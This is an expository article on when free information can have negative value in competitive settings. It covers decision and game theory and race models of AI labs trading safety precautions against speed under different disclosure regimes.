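# Negative value of information in competitive AI development

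## What it means for information to have value

In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the value of information is a decision maker's expected payoff if she has the information before she acts, minus her expected payoff if she acts without it. (An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability.) Free information never has a negative value for a person who decides alone, since she can always ignore it. This is no longer guaranteed under competition, because competitors respond to one another. The companies and states developing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) watch one another, so news that reaches one of them, or the mere belief that it has, can change what all of them do. Even free, true information can therefore leave the competitors, or people outside the competition, worse off than they would have been without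 it.

Information in AI development may concern how far a rival has progressed, how hard it is to make powerful systems safe, what harm an existing system could help cause, or a technical method that one laboratory offers to others. Whether it does damage depends on who learns it and what the others do next. The reasoning is easiest to follow starting from the simpler case of a single decision-maker.

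### A decision to release or delay

A developer has finished training an AI model and can release it now or delay. Releasing it now has a payoff of 100 if the model is safe and −400 if it is unsafe, and she estimates a 20% chance that it is unsafe. Delaying has a payoff of 40 in either case. The expected payoff of releasing now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0, so without more information she should delay.

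Suppose she can first run a free test that is always right. With probability 0.8 it shows that the model is safe, so she releases it and earns 100. With probability 0.2 it shows that the model is unsafe, so she delays and earns 40. Her expected payoff is 88 with the test and 40 without it, so the test is worth 48.

| | Model safe (80%) | Model unsafe (20%) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 100 | −400 | 0 |
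| Delay without testing | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Test, then choose | 100 | 40 | 88 |

Information has value to a lone decision maker only when it changes what she does. The test's value of 48 comes entirely from cases where the model is safe, because she then releases it and gets 100 instead of delaying and getting 40. If the model is unsafe, the test makes no difference, since she would have delayed anyway. Had she started from a 5% chance that the model was unsafe, she would have released it untested, for an expected payoff of 75. The test would then have been worth 22, all of it from preventing unsafe releases.

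Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that the test catches nine unsafe models in ten and wrongly flags one safe model in ten. Then 74 of every 100 models pass, and 2 of those are unsafe. If she releases the models that pass and delays the rest, her expected payoff is 74.4, so the test is worth 34.4. A weaker test that catches only four unsafe models in ten, with the same rate of false alarms, is worth nothing because she would delay whatever the result. She should release a model only when the chance that it is unsafe is below 12%, and that chance is still about 14% for models that pass the weaker test. The weaker test does her no harm, as long as she knows how weak it is.

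### Why the value is never negative for one decision maker

The general result carries the name of I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs the proof. Good was answering a challenge from the philosopher A. J. Ayer: why should anyone prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to one that rests on less? Good's answer compares two procedures. A decision maker who acts at once picks a single act, the one with the highest total over all the results that a test might have shown. A decision maker who tests first picks the best act separately for each result. Write *f(j, k)* for the part of the expected payoff that act *j* earns in the cases where the result is *k*. Then

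$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k)$$

In the release example with the perfect test, release earns 80 in the cases where the model is safe and −80 in the cases where it is not, while delay earns 32 and 8 respectively. Choosing the best act for each test result gives 80 + 8 = 88. Choosing one act for both results gives at most 40, since release totals 80 − 80 = 0 and delay totals 32 + 8 = 40. The two ways of choosing give the same total only when one act is best whatever the result, as with the weak test.

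Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* compares this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total net income and picks the best tax regime for each US state separately cannot do worse than one that picks a single regime for the whole country, because it could choose that same regime in every state. Likewise, a developer who tests can still delay release regardless of the result, which yields the 40 she would have had without testing, and she will follow a different rule only if it is better. Ahmed and Salow stress that the guarantee holds only in expectation. The imperfect test passes 2 unsafe models in every 100, and a developer who releases one of them would have done better without the test.

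The idea predates Good. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms describes two manuscript pages from the 1920s in which the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem. Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

The statistician David Blackwell asked more generally when one test is better than another for every decision maker, whatever her payoffs. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) treated one experiment as more informative than another if it lets her achieve anything the other would in every decision problem. With two possible states of the world, such as "safe" and "unsafe", he proved that this holds exactly when someone could reproduce the worse experiment by adding noise to the better one. For instance, the test that is right nine times in ten is the perfect test with one result in ten reversed at random,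 and this noise lowered its value from 48 to 34.4. Learning nothing is the extreme case of added noise, so a free test never lowers a decision maker's expected payoff, which is Good's theorem.

Many pairs of tests have no such ranking, so which test is better depends on whose losses one counts. Suppose a cautious test catches every unsafe model but also flags half of the safe ones, while a lenient test never flags a safe model but misses half of the unsafe ones. With the payoffs above, the cautious test is worth 24 to the developer and the lenient one 4. If she lost 50 instead of 400 from an unsafe release, the cautious test would be worth nothing and the lenient one 9.

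### What the theorem assumes

Good's result requires that the information be free, that the decision maker can ignore it, and that nobody else's behaviour depends on her having it.

Ahmed and Salow do not count information as free if getting it takes time or means losing an opportunity, even if it costs no money. A three-month safety evaluation is therefore not free to a developer whose closest rival is two months behind, however little it costs to run.

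Skyrms points out that the proof also assumes that the decision maker is certain she will revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best act. He gives the example of a compulsive loser who reads the evidence correctly and then picks the worst option. Someone who expects to do this has good reason to refuse the evidence.

The requirement about other people is part of a broader requirement that finding something out must not change anything the payoffs depend on. Skyrms gives an example of breaking it from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, he says he is, because he lit it a little while ago. The broader requirement also covers competitors, and it is much harder to avoid affecting them than to avoid lighting a match.

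Philosophers have found exceptions to the theorem even for a lone decision maker. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose hand can point in any of 60 directions. A glance narrows the hand's position to three candidates, the true position and its two neighbours. If the true position is odd, both neighbours are even, and vice versa, so the glance favours the wrong bet on odd or even. Someone who knows this beforehand should not look. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem also fails for people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as exact probabilities. The traditional reply, which Wheeler sets out, is that learning has a hidden drawback in each apparent exception. Whoever is right, these cases depend on unusual kinds of belief or observation. Competition, however, can make information harmful even to decision makers who have exact probabilities, observe accurately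 and reason without error.

### When rivals react

*On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that when a firm runs an experiment to learn about nature, the experiment may also alter its competitors, who are part of its environment. The state of the world is then no longer independent of what the firm does.

Competing AI developers are building systems whose alignment is uncertain, meaning that the systems may not reliably pursue the aims their developers intend. They can respond by racing, which means developing capabilities as fast as possible, or by pacing, which means holding capabilities back so that safety work can keep up. Pacing became a public demand in 2026. A July statement by employees of the leading AI companies, quoted in Willison (2026), asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".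 In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) posted in September, state lawmakers urged the laboratories to work together until progress on alignment and safety had overtaken progress on capabilities.

Arguments about races usually assume a safety-performance trade-off, in which effort spent on precautions reduces the chance of finishing first. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes teams that know how hard alignment is and are still tempted to move resources from safety to capabilities to win. The assumption is plausible but does not always hold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the outcome. A developer whose customers pay for reliability may fall behind by skipping tests.

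Where the trade-off holds, the free test can backfire. Suppose that a rival is finishing a similar model and has planned several months of safety evaluations. It hears that the developer has run the perfect test, but not what the result was. The rival knows that a good result would bring an immediate release, so to avoid coming second it cuts its own evaluations short and releases a model that the full evaluations would have stopped. The accident that follows hurts both companies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same pressure in the industry, where companies respond to competitors' announcements of breakthroughs by rushing out their own releases, often shortening planned safety evaluations.

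The change in the rival's conduct is a rival response, and the developer cannot cancel it by ignoring her result. The rival moved because she had the information, before it saw what she did with it. A promise to ignore the result would not help much either, since the rival can see that releasing is in her interest once she has a good result. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) makes this point about a firm that observes a competitor's move and cannot credibly behave as if it had not. One could still count the damage as a hidden drawback of learning the result, but its size would depend on what the rival knew, since the same test run in secret would have given the rival no reason to hurry before the release.

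### Comparing outcomes when several parties choose

When several parties are involved, the value of information depends on how it changes the equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Two laboratories that have both cut their evaluations may be in equilibrium even if both would prefer that both evaluated fully, because a laboratory that restored its evaluations alone would fall behind. New information can move the parties to a different equilibrium, and its value to each party is that party's expected payoff in the new equilibrium minus its expected payoff in the old one. Bertschinger and colleagues note that a game can have several equilibria both before and after the information arrives, so the value depends on which two are compared.

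The value of information also depends on who knows that it has arrived. Information is private if only one actor knows it, and public if every actor knows it and knows that all the others do too. A laboratory that learns something privately can act on it while its rivals carry on as before, but once the fact is public, each laboratory must also allow for how the others will respond. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a race model, published by Armstrong and colleagues in 2016, that compares three cases: the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Intermediate cases are common, as in the example above, where the rival knew that a test result existed but not what it was. Racing may itself keep more information private, since it is likely to promote secrecy, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues.

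A claim that information has negative value should specify for whom, because the same information can affect the learner, all the competitors and the public differently. Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, use small games to show that information can benefit all the players, only the one who receives it, only the one who does not, or neither. The public is a further party that bears some of the consequences without making any of the choices. For example, if two developers discover that a compulsory safety test is easy to pass, both may save money while leaving the public worse off.

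Information can hurt the public even when the developer has no rival. In the earlier example of a lone developer with a test that is right nine times in ten, the public might lose 5,000 from an unsafe release, instead of the 400 she loses, with all other payoffs the same as hers. Without the test she delays, and the public gets 40. With it she releases every model that passes, and 2 in 100 of all models are unsafe but pass, so the public's expected payoff falls to 72 − 100 + 10.4 = −17.6. The test is worth 34.4 to her and −57.6 to the public. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which applies only to the person whose payoffs guide the decision.

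## Why more information can hurt when several players act

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose. In some of its examples, information causes harm, and these examples are simple enough for a reader to trace each loss to its cause.

### A follower who sees the leader's choice

Two producers sell the same product and have no costs. The price is 12 minus their total output. A producer who expects her rival to make *q* units maximizes her profit by making (12 − *q*)/2. If both choose at the same moment, the equilibrium is 4 units each, because 4 is the best reply to 4. The price is then 4, and each producer earns 16.

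Suppose instead that one of them, the leader, chooses first, and the other, the follower, sees his choice before making her own. He knows that she will see it and will cut her output by half a unit for every extra unit he makes. Her cuts soften the fall in price, so he raises his output from 4 to 6, and she produces 3. The price is 3, the leader earns 18, and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less than she would earn if she couldn't see his choice.

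If she could commit to making 4 units whatever she saw, he would do best to make 4 as well, and she would earn 16 again. But the commitment is not credible, because once he has made 6 units, she earns 9 by making 3 and only 8 by making 4. He can work this out before he chooses. Buyers gain, since the price has fallen from 4 to 3.

The follower loses because her best response when the leader increases his effort is to reduce hers. In some other races, each competitor responds to a rival's increased effort by working harder too. A leader who knows that the follower is watching then has a reason to hold back, and her ability to observe his effort can help them both.

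### News that arrives before people can agree

Public news can harm everyone who hears it, as Hirshleifer showed in *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Suppose one of two people will receive 100 and the other nothing, with even odds. Each person's utility (a number for how good an outcome is for that person) is the square root of their wealth, so both dislike risk. If they agree beforehand to share equally, each has 50 for certain and a utility of 7.07. If someone will announce the winner before they can agree, the winner will have no reason to share. Before the announcement, each therefore has an even chance of a utility of 10 or 0, which is 5 on average.

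A guaranteed 25 would also give a utility of 5, so each would pay up to 25, or half of his 50, to keep the announcer quiet. Hirshleifer likewise concludes that risk-averse traders in a market would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal, before they trade, which state of the world is coming.

Now suppose that only one of the two finds out who will win, and his partner suspects nothing. He agrees to share only if he will lose, which raises his expected utility to 8.54 and lowers his partner's to 3.54. But if the partner knows that he has found out, even without knowing the result, the partner will reason that he would offer to share only if he had lost. The partner therefore refuses, and both have an expected utility of 5, just as if the news had been public. Two laboratories that might agree to slow down together, or to share the gains from a breakthrough, are in a similar position as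 long as neither knows which of them is ahead.

In Hirshleifer's model, people hold claims to corn that pay out in only one of two future states. Someone who secretly learns which state is coming can sell his worthless claims at the old prices and buy useful ones. In the numerical example, this raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21. If everyone learns the same thing and all hold the same claims, prices adjust at once and expected utility stays at 9.54. People therefore have a reason to spend real resources on information that only moves wealth between them. Hirshleifer compares this to a horse race that costs $100 to stage and reveals which horse is fastest, which is worth $5 to society. Several owners will still jointly pay for the race if each is convinced that his own horse will win him $90 in bets.

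Hirshleifer states two limits to this argument. News that arrives after people have traded does no such harm, because they have already insured themselves. News can also improve what people produce. In the corn model, each person can invest one unit to obtain either 25 units in the more likely state or 24 in the other. At the original prices, everyone chooses the 24. If public news reveals that the more likely state is coming, everyone switches to the investment that yields 25. A person who learns this in secret keeps making the useless investment, because he can sell the result to people who do not know. An announcement does harm on balance if the loss of insurance outweighs the improvement in production.

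### Who gains and who loses

A card game devised by Bassan and colleagues, and described in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021), shows how much players' winnings can depend on who knows what. Someone draws a card that is equally likely to be red or black. Ann guesses its colour aloud, and then Ben guesses. If they name the same colour, each receives $2. If they differ, whoever is right receives $6 and the other receives nothing.

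When neither Ann nor Ben knows the colour, Ben does best to contradict Ann, and each receives $3 on average. When both know it, both name the true colour and each receives $2.

| Who knows the colour | Ann expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $3 | $3 |
| Both | $2 | $2 |
| Ben only | $1 | $4 |
| Ann only, and Ben knows that she does | $2 | $2 |
| Ann only, in secret | $6 | $0 |

Knowing the colour is worth $3 to Ann if Ben doesn't know that she knows it, but costs her $1 if he does, because he then copies her. Bassan and colleagues conclude that in such situations, what players know about one another's knowledge matters as well as what they know about the world.

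Their work also shows that extra information does not hurt a player in some games, including zero-sum games, in which whatever one player gains the other loses. In a zero-sum game, each player can secure a certain amount whatever the opponent does. Extra information cannot lower that amount, because she can ignore it, and in equilibrium she receives exactly that amount. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove the result for a broad class of zero-sum games. The players must also start from the same beliefs, and Bassan and colleagues find that even a small departure from zero-sum payoffs or shared beliefs can make a player refuse information. A race in which only coming first mattered would be zero-sum, but AI development is not, because an accident could harm every competitor.

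Information can also help everyone when interests coincide. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) shows that it can do so when, among all the results the players could achieve with the information, one is best for every player. That result is then an equilibrium, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. If the players disagree about which achievable result is best, one can always construct a game with the same range of payoffs in which some player prefers to know less. The condition is demanding, and it does not guarantee that the players will reach the best result. Two laboratories might both prefer joint pacing to everything else and still race, because each expects the other to race.

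An outsider who holds the information may be able to choose among the possible results. Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, use the term "maven" for someone who knows something relevant to a game but is not a player in it. They study the outcomes that the maven can make the only equilibrium by deciding what to pass on, and calculate the value of the maven's information from those outcomes. In the card game, a maven who knew the colour could offer to tell Ben alone. Ben would pay up to $1 for this and Ann up to $2 to prevent it, so the maven might earn most by keeping quiet. An outside evaluator who tests the models of two rival laboratories could have similar power over them, even if the evaluator did not want to use it.

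Bertschinger and colleagues ask how common the problem is. They consider a very small change in how noisy a player's observations are, and divide the resulting change in her equilibrium payoff by the change in the amount of information she receives:

$$\text{marginal value of information} = \frac{\langle \nabla V,\ \delta\theta\rangle}{\langle \nabla f,\ \delta\theta\rangle}$$

Here *θ* lists the features of the game, including the noise, and *δθ* is a small change to them. *V* is her expected payoff and *f* is the amount of information. Unless *V* and *f* rise and fall in exactly the same directions, some change raises *f* and lowers *V*. They prove that almost every game therefore allows a negative value of information, unless one restricts in advance which changes count. They also specify when all the players would be better off if they all had less information.

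The result for a single player does not cover every increase in information. A change can raise the total amount of information while replacing useful facts with useless ones, and that would hurt a lone decision maker too. The two-producer game is stronger evidence about competition because the follower gains an observation and keeps everything she already knew.

### Public news in a contest for a prize

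News that raises or lowers the stakes of a race has a less obvious effect. *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests* (Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz, 2015) studies contests in which a competitor's chance of winning equals their share of total effort. Economists use such contests to model patent races and innovation tournaments. Better public information lets competitors fit their effort to the prize, but also makes it harder for them to hold their effort down when the prize is large.

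If effort consists only of spending money, the two effects cancel. Suppose two competitors seek a prize that is equally likely to be worth 40 or 160. If neither knows which, each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25. If both know, each spends 10 on the small prize and 40 on the large one, and expects a net gain of 10 or 40, which also averages 25.

With other costs of effort, whether public information raises or lowers the competitors' expected payoffs depends on how sharply the cost of one more unit rises as effort grows. Einy and colleagues measure this by *x d″(x)/d′(x)*, where *d(x)* is the cost of effort *x*. If the measure increases with effort, public information never lowers expected payoffs, and if it decreases, information never raises them. For example, when effort *x* costs *x* + *x*², the measure increases, and news about the same prize raises each competitor's expected gain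 from 35.85 to 35.94 while average effort falls from 3.29 to 3.11. In an earlier article on markets with two producers, Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) likewise found that public information has a positive value in some industries and a negative value in others.

Competition for a prize therefore doesn't by itself make public news harmful to the competitors. But these payoffs leave out any harm to others. Suppose that effort means haste, and that each competitor's expected harm to the public is her effort squared, divided by 100. With the effort levels from the example where effort is money, the news would raise that harm from 6.25 to an average of 8.5, while leaving the competitors no worse off.

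### The better-informed firm can lose the race

Awaya and Krishna (2021) analyse a research race between an established firm and a startup in *Startups and Upstarts*. Neither firm knows whether the innovation is feasible, but each receives a private signal about this before the race starts. The established firm's signal is more accurate, and the firms are otherwise identical. Each pays a running cost until it succeeds or quits, and the winner takes everything. A firm that quits cannot return, and its rival sees immediately that it has quit.

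In one equilibrium, the startup wins more often and has the higher expected profit. An established firm with a bad signal quits early, because learning the startup's weak signal is not worth the cost of waiting. The startup waits, because its rival's decision to stay or quit reveals a more accurate signal than its own. The firms quit at the same time unless the established firm has a bad signal and the startup a good one. In that case the established firm leaves, and the startup carries on alone and sometimes succeeds. When the gap in accuracy is large, this is the only equilibrium outcome.

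In the 2019 working paper, Awaya and Krishna show that each firm's expected profit rises with the accuracy of its own signal. The established firm earns less than its rival, but it would earn even less with a poorer signal, so it should still want its information. Awaya and Krishna also find that the better-informed firm earns more if firms cannot see each other quit, which confirms that the established firm's disadvantage comes from what the startup learns by watching it.

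*On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) makes the same distinction with a simpler game. Two players decide whether to invest in a project of uncertain quality, and anyone who invests alone earns 1 less than if both had invested. One player knows the quality exactly, and the other has a rough signal. When the project is middling, worth 0.75 to each if both invest, the expert always invests but her partner does so only half the time. The expert knows the project's quality but can't be sure her partner will invest. She expects to earn 0.25 and her partner 0.375, because only the expert ever invests alone. This again compares two players, and does not show that the expert would gain by knowing less.

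### Neyman's objection

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argued that the usual comparison of equilibria with and without the information is untenable, because the two games differ both in what a player knows and in what everyone else knows about her. In Neyman's view, both situations belong in one larger game, where the other players may be unsure which situation they are in.

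If only one player's information improves, the others don't know about the improvement and cannot adjust to it. Their behavior therefore stays the same, so the theorem for a lone decision maker applies and the better-informed player cannot be worse off.

Suppose the leader in the two-producer example thinks there is a chance *p* that the follower can see his output. In equilibrium he makes 12/(3 − *p*) units. If *p* is 1/2, he makes 4.8 units, and the follower makes 3.6 whether she sees his output or only predicts it. She earns 12.96 either way, so looking does not hurt her, as Neyman's result requires. But she earns about 3 less than the 16 she would earn if the leader were sure that she could not see his output. This loss comes from the leader's belief that she might see it, so she would bear it even if she never looked.

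This protection therefore holds only while the learning stays secret. It applies to a laboratory that runs an internal test its rivals don't know about until they have made their own choices. It does not apply to public news, which informs everyone at once, as when someone announces the winner to the two people who were about to share. It also protects only the learner. In the card game, Ann's secret knowledge costs Ben $3.

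The objection also matters less for policy than for a player deciding whether to look. A government that made laboratories disclose their test results would change the rules for all of them, and all of them would know it. To decide whether to require disclosure, the government needs to compare the equilibria of two different games.

### Separating the direct effect from the rival response

Neyman's argument suggests a way to divide the value of information into two parts. The direct effect is the change in a player's expected payoff if she learns something and everyone else acts as before. The rival-response effect is the further change once the others adjust and she adjusts to them in turn. Write *u*(learns, respond) for her expected payoff, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no in each place:

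$$u(1,1)-u(0,0)=\underbrace{[u(1,0)-u(0,0)]}_{\text{direct effect}}+\underbrace{[u(1,1)-u(1,0)]}_{\text{rival-response effect}}$$

The direct effect never hurts the learner under the assumptions of the theorem for a lone decision maker. She can therefore lose overall only if a rival's response harms her more than the direct effect helps her.

| Information | For whom | Direct effect | Rival-response effect | Value |
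|---|---|---|---|---|
| The follower sees the leader's output, and he knows it | Follower | 0 | −7 | −7 |
| Someone announces the winner before the two can agree to share | Each person | +1.46 | −3.54 | −2.07 |
| Ann learns the colour, and Ben knows it | Ann | +3 | −4 | −1 |

The figures for sharing are in units of utility, and the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding. They also show why two people may each want to learn something that leaves both worse off. Either would gain 1.46 by learning it alone and in secret, but each loses 3.54 when the other stops sharing.

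The direct effect is zero for anyone who doesn't learn the information, so its whole value to them comes from how others respond to it. The public is usually in this position. The response can also be helpful, for instance if a laboratory hears that a rival has found a dangerous flaw in a method they both use, and stops using it. A developer can estimate the direct effect from her own options and payoffs, as in the release example, but to estimate the response she must also know what her rivals would hear, what they would infer from it and what they stand to gain or lose.

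## Learning how close a rival is: what the models show

Race models quantify how competitors respond to news about one another's progress. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013, published in a journal in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a model that several later ones extend. They were surprised to find that a race becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A later model that allows for luck reverses part of this result.

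### Capability, precautions and enmity

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's system works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

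The maximum *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with haste. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. This is rarely enough to overtake a stronger team when *µ* is 10, but when *µ* is 0.1 it is always enough unless the stronger team cuts its precautions too.

### How careful the teams are

Armstrong and colleagues solve for the equilibrium when the teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. The winner's safety level in the three cases is

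$$s_{\text{none}}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\mu}{en}\right),\qquad s_{\text{own}}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{c}{en-e+1}\right),\qquad s_{\text{all}}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\Delta}{e}\right)$$

where *c* is the winner's capability and Δ is its lead over the second-best team.

When no team has any information, all the teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *es*, so the expected gain is *εes*/*µ*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*, because the team bears the extra risk only if it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *s* is *µ*/(*en*).

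A team that knows only its own capability takes more care the stronger it is. With two teams, suppose each sets its safety at a fixed multiple *k* of its capability *c*. Cutting safety by *ε* lets a team overtake a rival whose capability is up to *ε*/(1 − *k*) higher. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/((1 − *k*)*µ*), and each such win is worth *ekc*. The team also loses *ε* times *c*/*µ*, the chance that it would have won anyway. The gain equals the loss when *k* is 1/(1 + *e*). A weak team takes less care because it would probably lose the race otherwise, so it has little to lose by taking risks.

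### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety depends only on the size of its lead. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.9 and 1.7 and an enmity of 1. If the leader takes full precautions, its score is 0.9. The second team can beat this by setting its safety just below 0.8. That gives it almost an 80% chance of a safe success, which is far better for it than letting the leader win. The leader foresees this and cuts its precautions until overtaking it is no longer worthwhile for the second team.

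To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must set its safety just below *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it stays behind, it receives (1 − *e*)*s*. The two payoffs are equal when *s* is Δ/*e*, which here is 0.2. The leader therefore sets its safety at 0.2 and wins, with an 80% chance of disaster. If each team had known only its own capability, with *µ* at 2, the leader would have set its safety at 0.95 and the chance of disaster would have been 5%.

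Publicity has the opposite effect when the teams are far apart. If their capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, a leader that cannot see its rival sets its safety at 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. A leader that can see its rival knows that its lead of 1.1 is too large for the rival to close even by taking no precautions, so it takes full precautions.

The average risk depends on how often each situation arises. For two teams, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

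| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability *µ* | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% | 44% | 19% |

With an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2, teams that don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, take full precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the winner's capability averages 4/3 and its safety averages half that, or 2/3, so the overall risk of disaster is 33%. If teams know everyone's capabilities, the overall risk rises to 42%. Races are then perfectly safe when the lead is at least 1, which happens a quarter of the time, but the risk is above 80% when the lead is below 0.2, which happens 19% of the time.

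With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. A leader that can see its rival's capability takes full precautions once its lead reaches 0.5. But a team that sees only its own capability never does, since even the strongest possible team, with a capability of 1, sets its safety at 2/3 in case its rival is almost as strong. At this enmity, public knowledge remains safer until *µ* reaches about 1.67.

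As *µ* grows, private knowledge becomes much safer than public knowledge. When knowledge is private, a race is high-risk only if all *n* teams are weak, and the chance of this falls in proportion to 1/*µ*ⁿ. Public knowledge makes a race high-risk whenever the top two teams are close, which becomes less likely only in proportion to 1/*µ*. Adding teams widens the gap. With an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 10, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 10% to 22% if capabilities are public. If they are private, it lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

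### What the information is worth to the teams

Before anyone knows who is ahead, two teams with an enmity of 1 and a *µ* of 2 each expect a payoff of 0.5. This falls to 0.33 if each learns its own capability, and to 0.29 if each also learns its rival's. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, the three payoffs are 0.75, 0.33 and 0.44, so a team that already knows its own capability gains 0.10 if both teams disclose theirs. For a given enmity, a team's expected payoff is proportional to the chance of avoiding disaster, so a public that cares only about avoiding disaster would rank the three cases in the same order as the teams.

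The direct effect of the information is still positive, as it must be. In the first of these examples, two ignorant teams both take full precautions. If one of them secretly learned both capabilities, it would keep full precautions when it was ahead and, when it was behind by less than 1, cut them just enough to overtake its rival. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.5 to 0.71, while its rival's would fall to 0.13 and the risk of disaster would rise from 0 to 17%. When both teams know both capabilities and respond to each other, each expects 0.29. The direct effect is therefore +0.21 and the rival-response effect is −0.42.

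### When luck can decide the race

In the model so far, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for two competing states. If *k*₁ and *k*₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

$$\Pr(\text{1 wins})=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-m(k_1-k_2)]}$$

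The parameter *m* is decisiveness. When *m* is 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 60% of the time when *m* is 2, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck makes a narrow lead less dangerous because a small cut in precautions no longer guarantees victory. For two states that know they are equally capable, the equations give a safety level of 2/(*me*), capped at 1. With an enmity of 0.9, both states take full precautions until *m* reaches about 2.2. Their safety is 0.37 when *m* is 6 and 0.11 when *m* is 20, whereas it would be 0 without luck.

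Lower decisiveness gives luck a larger role in who wins. This affects a state less when it cannot see its rival's capabilities, because it already doubts whether a small cut in safety would change the result. A drop in decisiveness therefore reduces risk more when capabilities are public than when they are private.

Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that revealing capabilities can weaken competition if states learn that they are far apart, or intensify it if they learn that they are close. In their main numerical example, with *µ* at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, private knowledge is riskier than public knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and public knowledge is riskier above that. Ignorance of all capabilities is never riskier than private knowledge, at any level of decisiveness.

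Public knowledge is not always riskier when decisiveness is high. When decisiveness is so extreme that luck plays no part, the formulas give a risk of about 49% under both private and public knowledge for the values in that example, so the difference disappears again. With an enmity of 0.5 and a *µ* of 1, public knowledge is clearly safer even without luck, as the table shows. Disclosure is most dangerous when small leads are decisive, enmity is high and capability counts for much more than haste.

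It is hard to say whether AI competition is above or below the threshold. When *m* is 6, a state level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 65% by giving up a tenth of full safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, but suggest that states probably believe it is high if they expect rapid progress or are certain about the key technical facts, as the builders of the first atomic bomb increasingly were.

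On this view, decisiveness is low early in a technology's development and high near the end. A rule requiring laboratories to disclose their capabilities could therefore reduce risk for years and later increase it. Exaggerated claims that success is near can also do harm by making a race seem more decisive than it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a state might cut corners simply because it believes its rival thinks the race is decisive.

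### The jump at the finishing line

Some critics trace the danger in the original model to its rule for choosing the winner. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 essay, starts with a race between two equally well-funded players in which whoever spends more on capabilities is certain to win. A player who is just behind can go from certain defeat to certain victory by moving a tiny amount of money from safety to capabilities. This adds only a tiny risk for a much larger gain, so it is always worthwhile, even if the player would much prefer a rival's safe system to a disaster.

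If the chance of winning rises smoothly with spending, the move pays only under a specific condition. A player should shift resources from safety to capabilities if

$$\frac{\text{relative fall in the chance of a safe system}}{\text{relative rise in the chance of winning}}\;<\;1-(1-e)\frac{s_2}{s_1}$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the chances that the player's own system and the rival's system would be safe. With equal safety levels, the right-hand side is just the enmity. If enmity is 0.5, a player with an even chance of winning should give up 1% of its chance of a safe system only if this raises its chance of winning by more than 2%, from 50% to over 51%.

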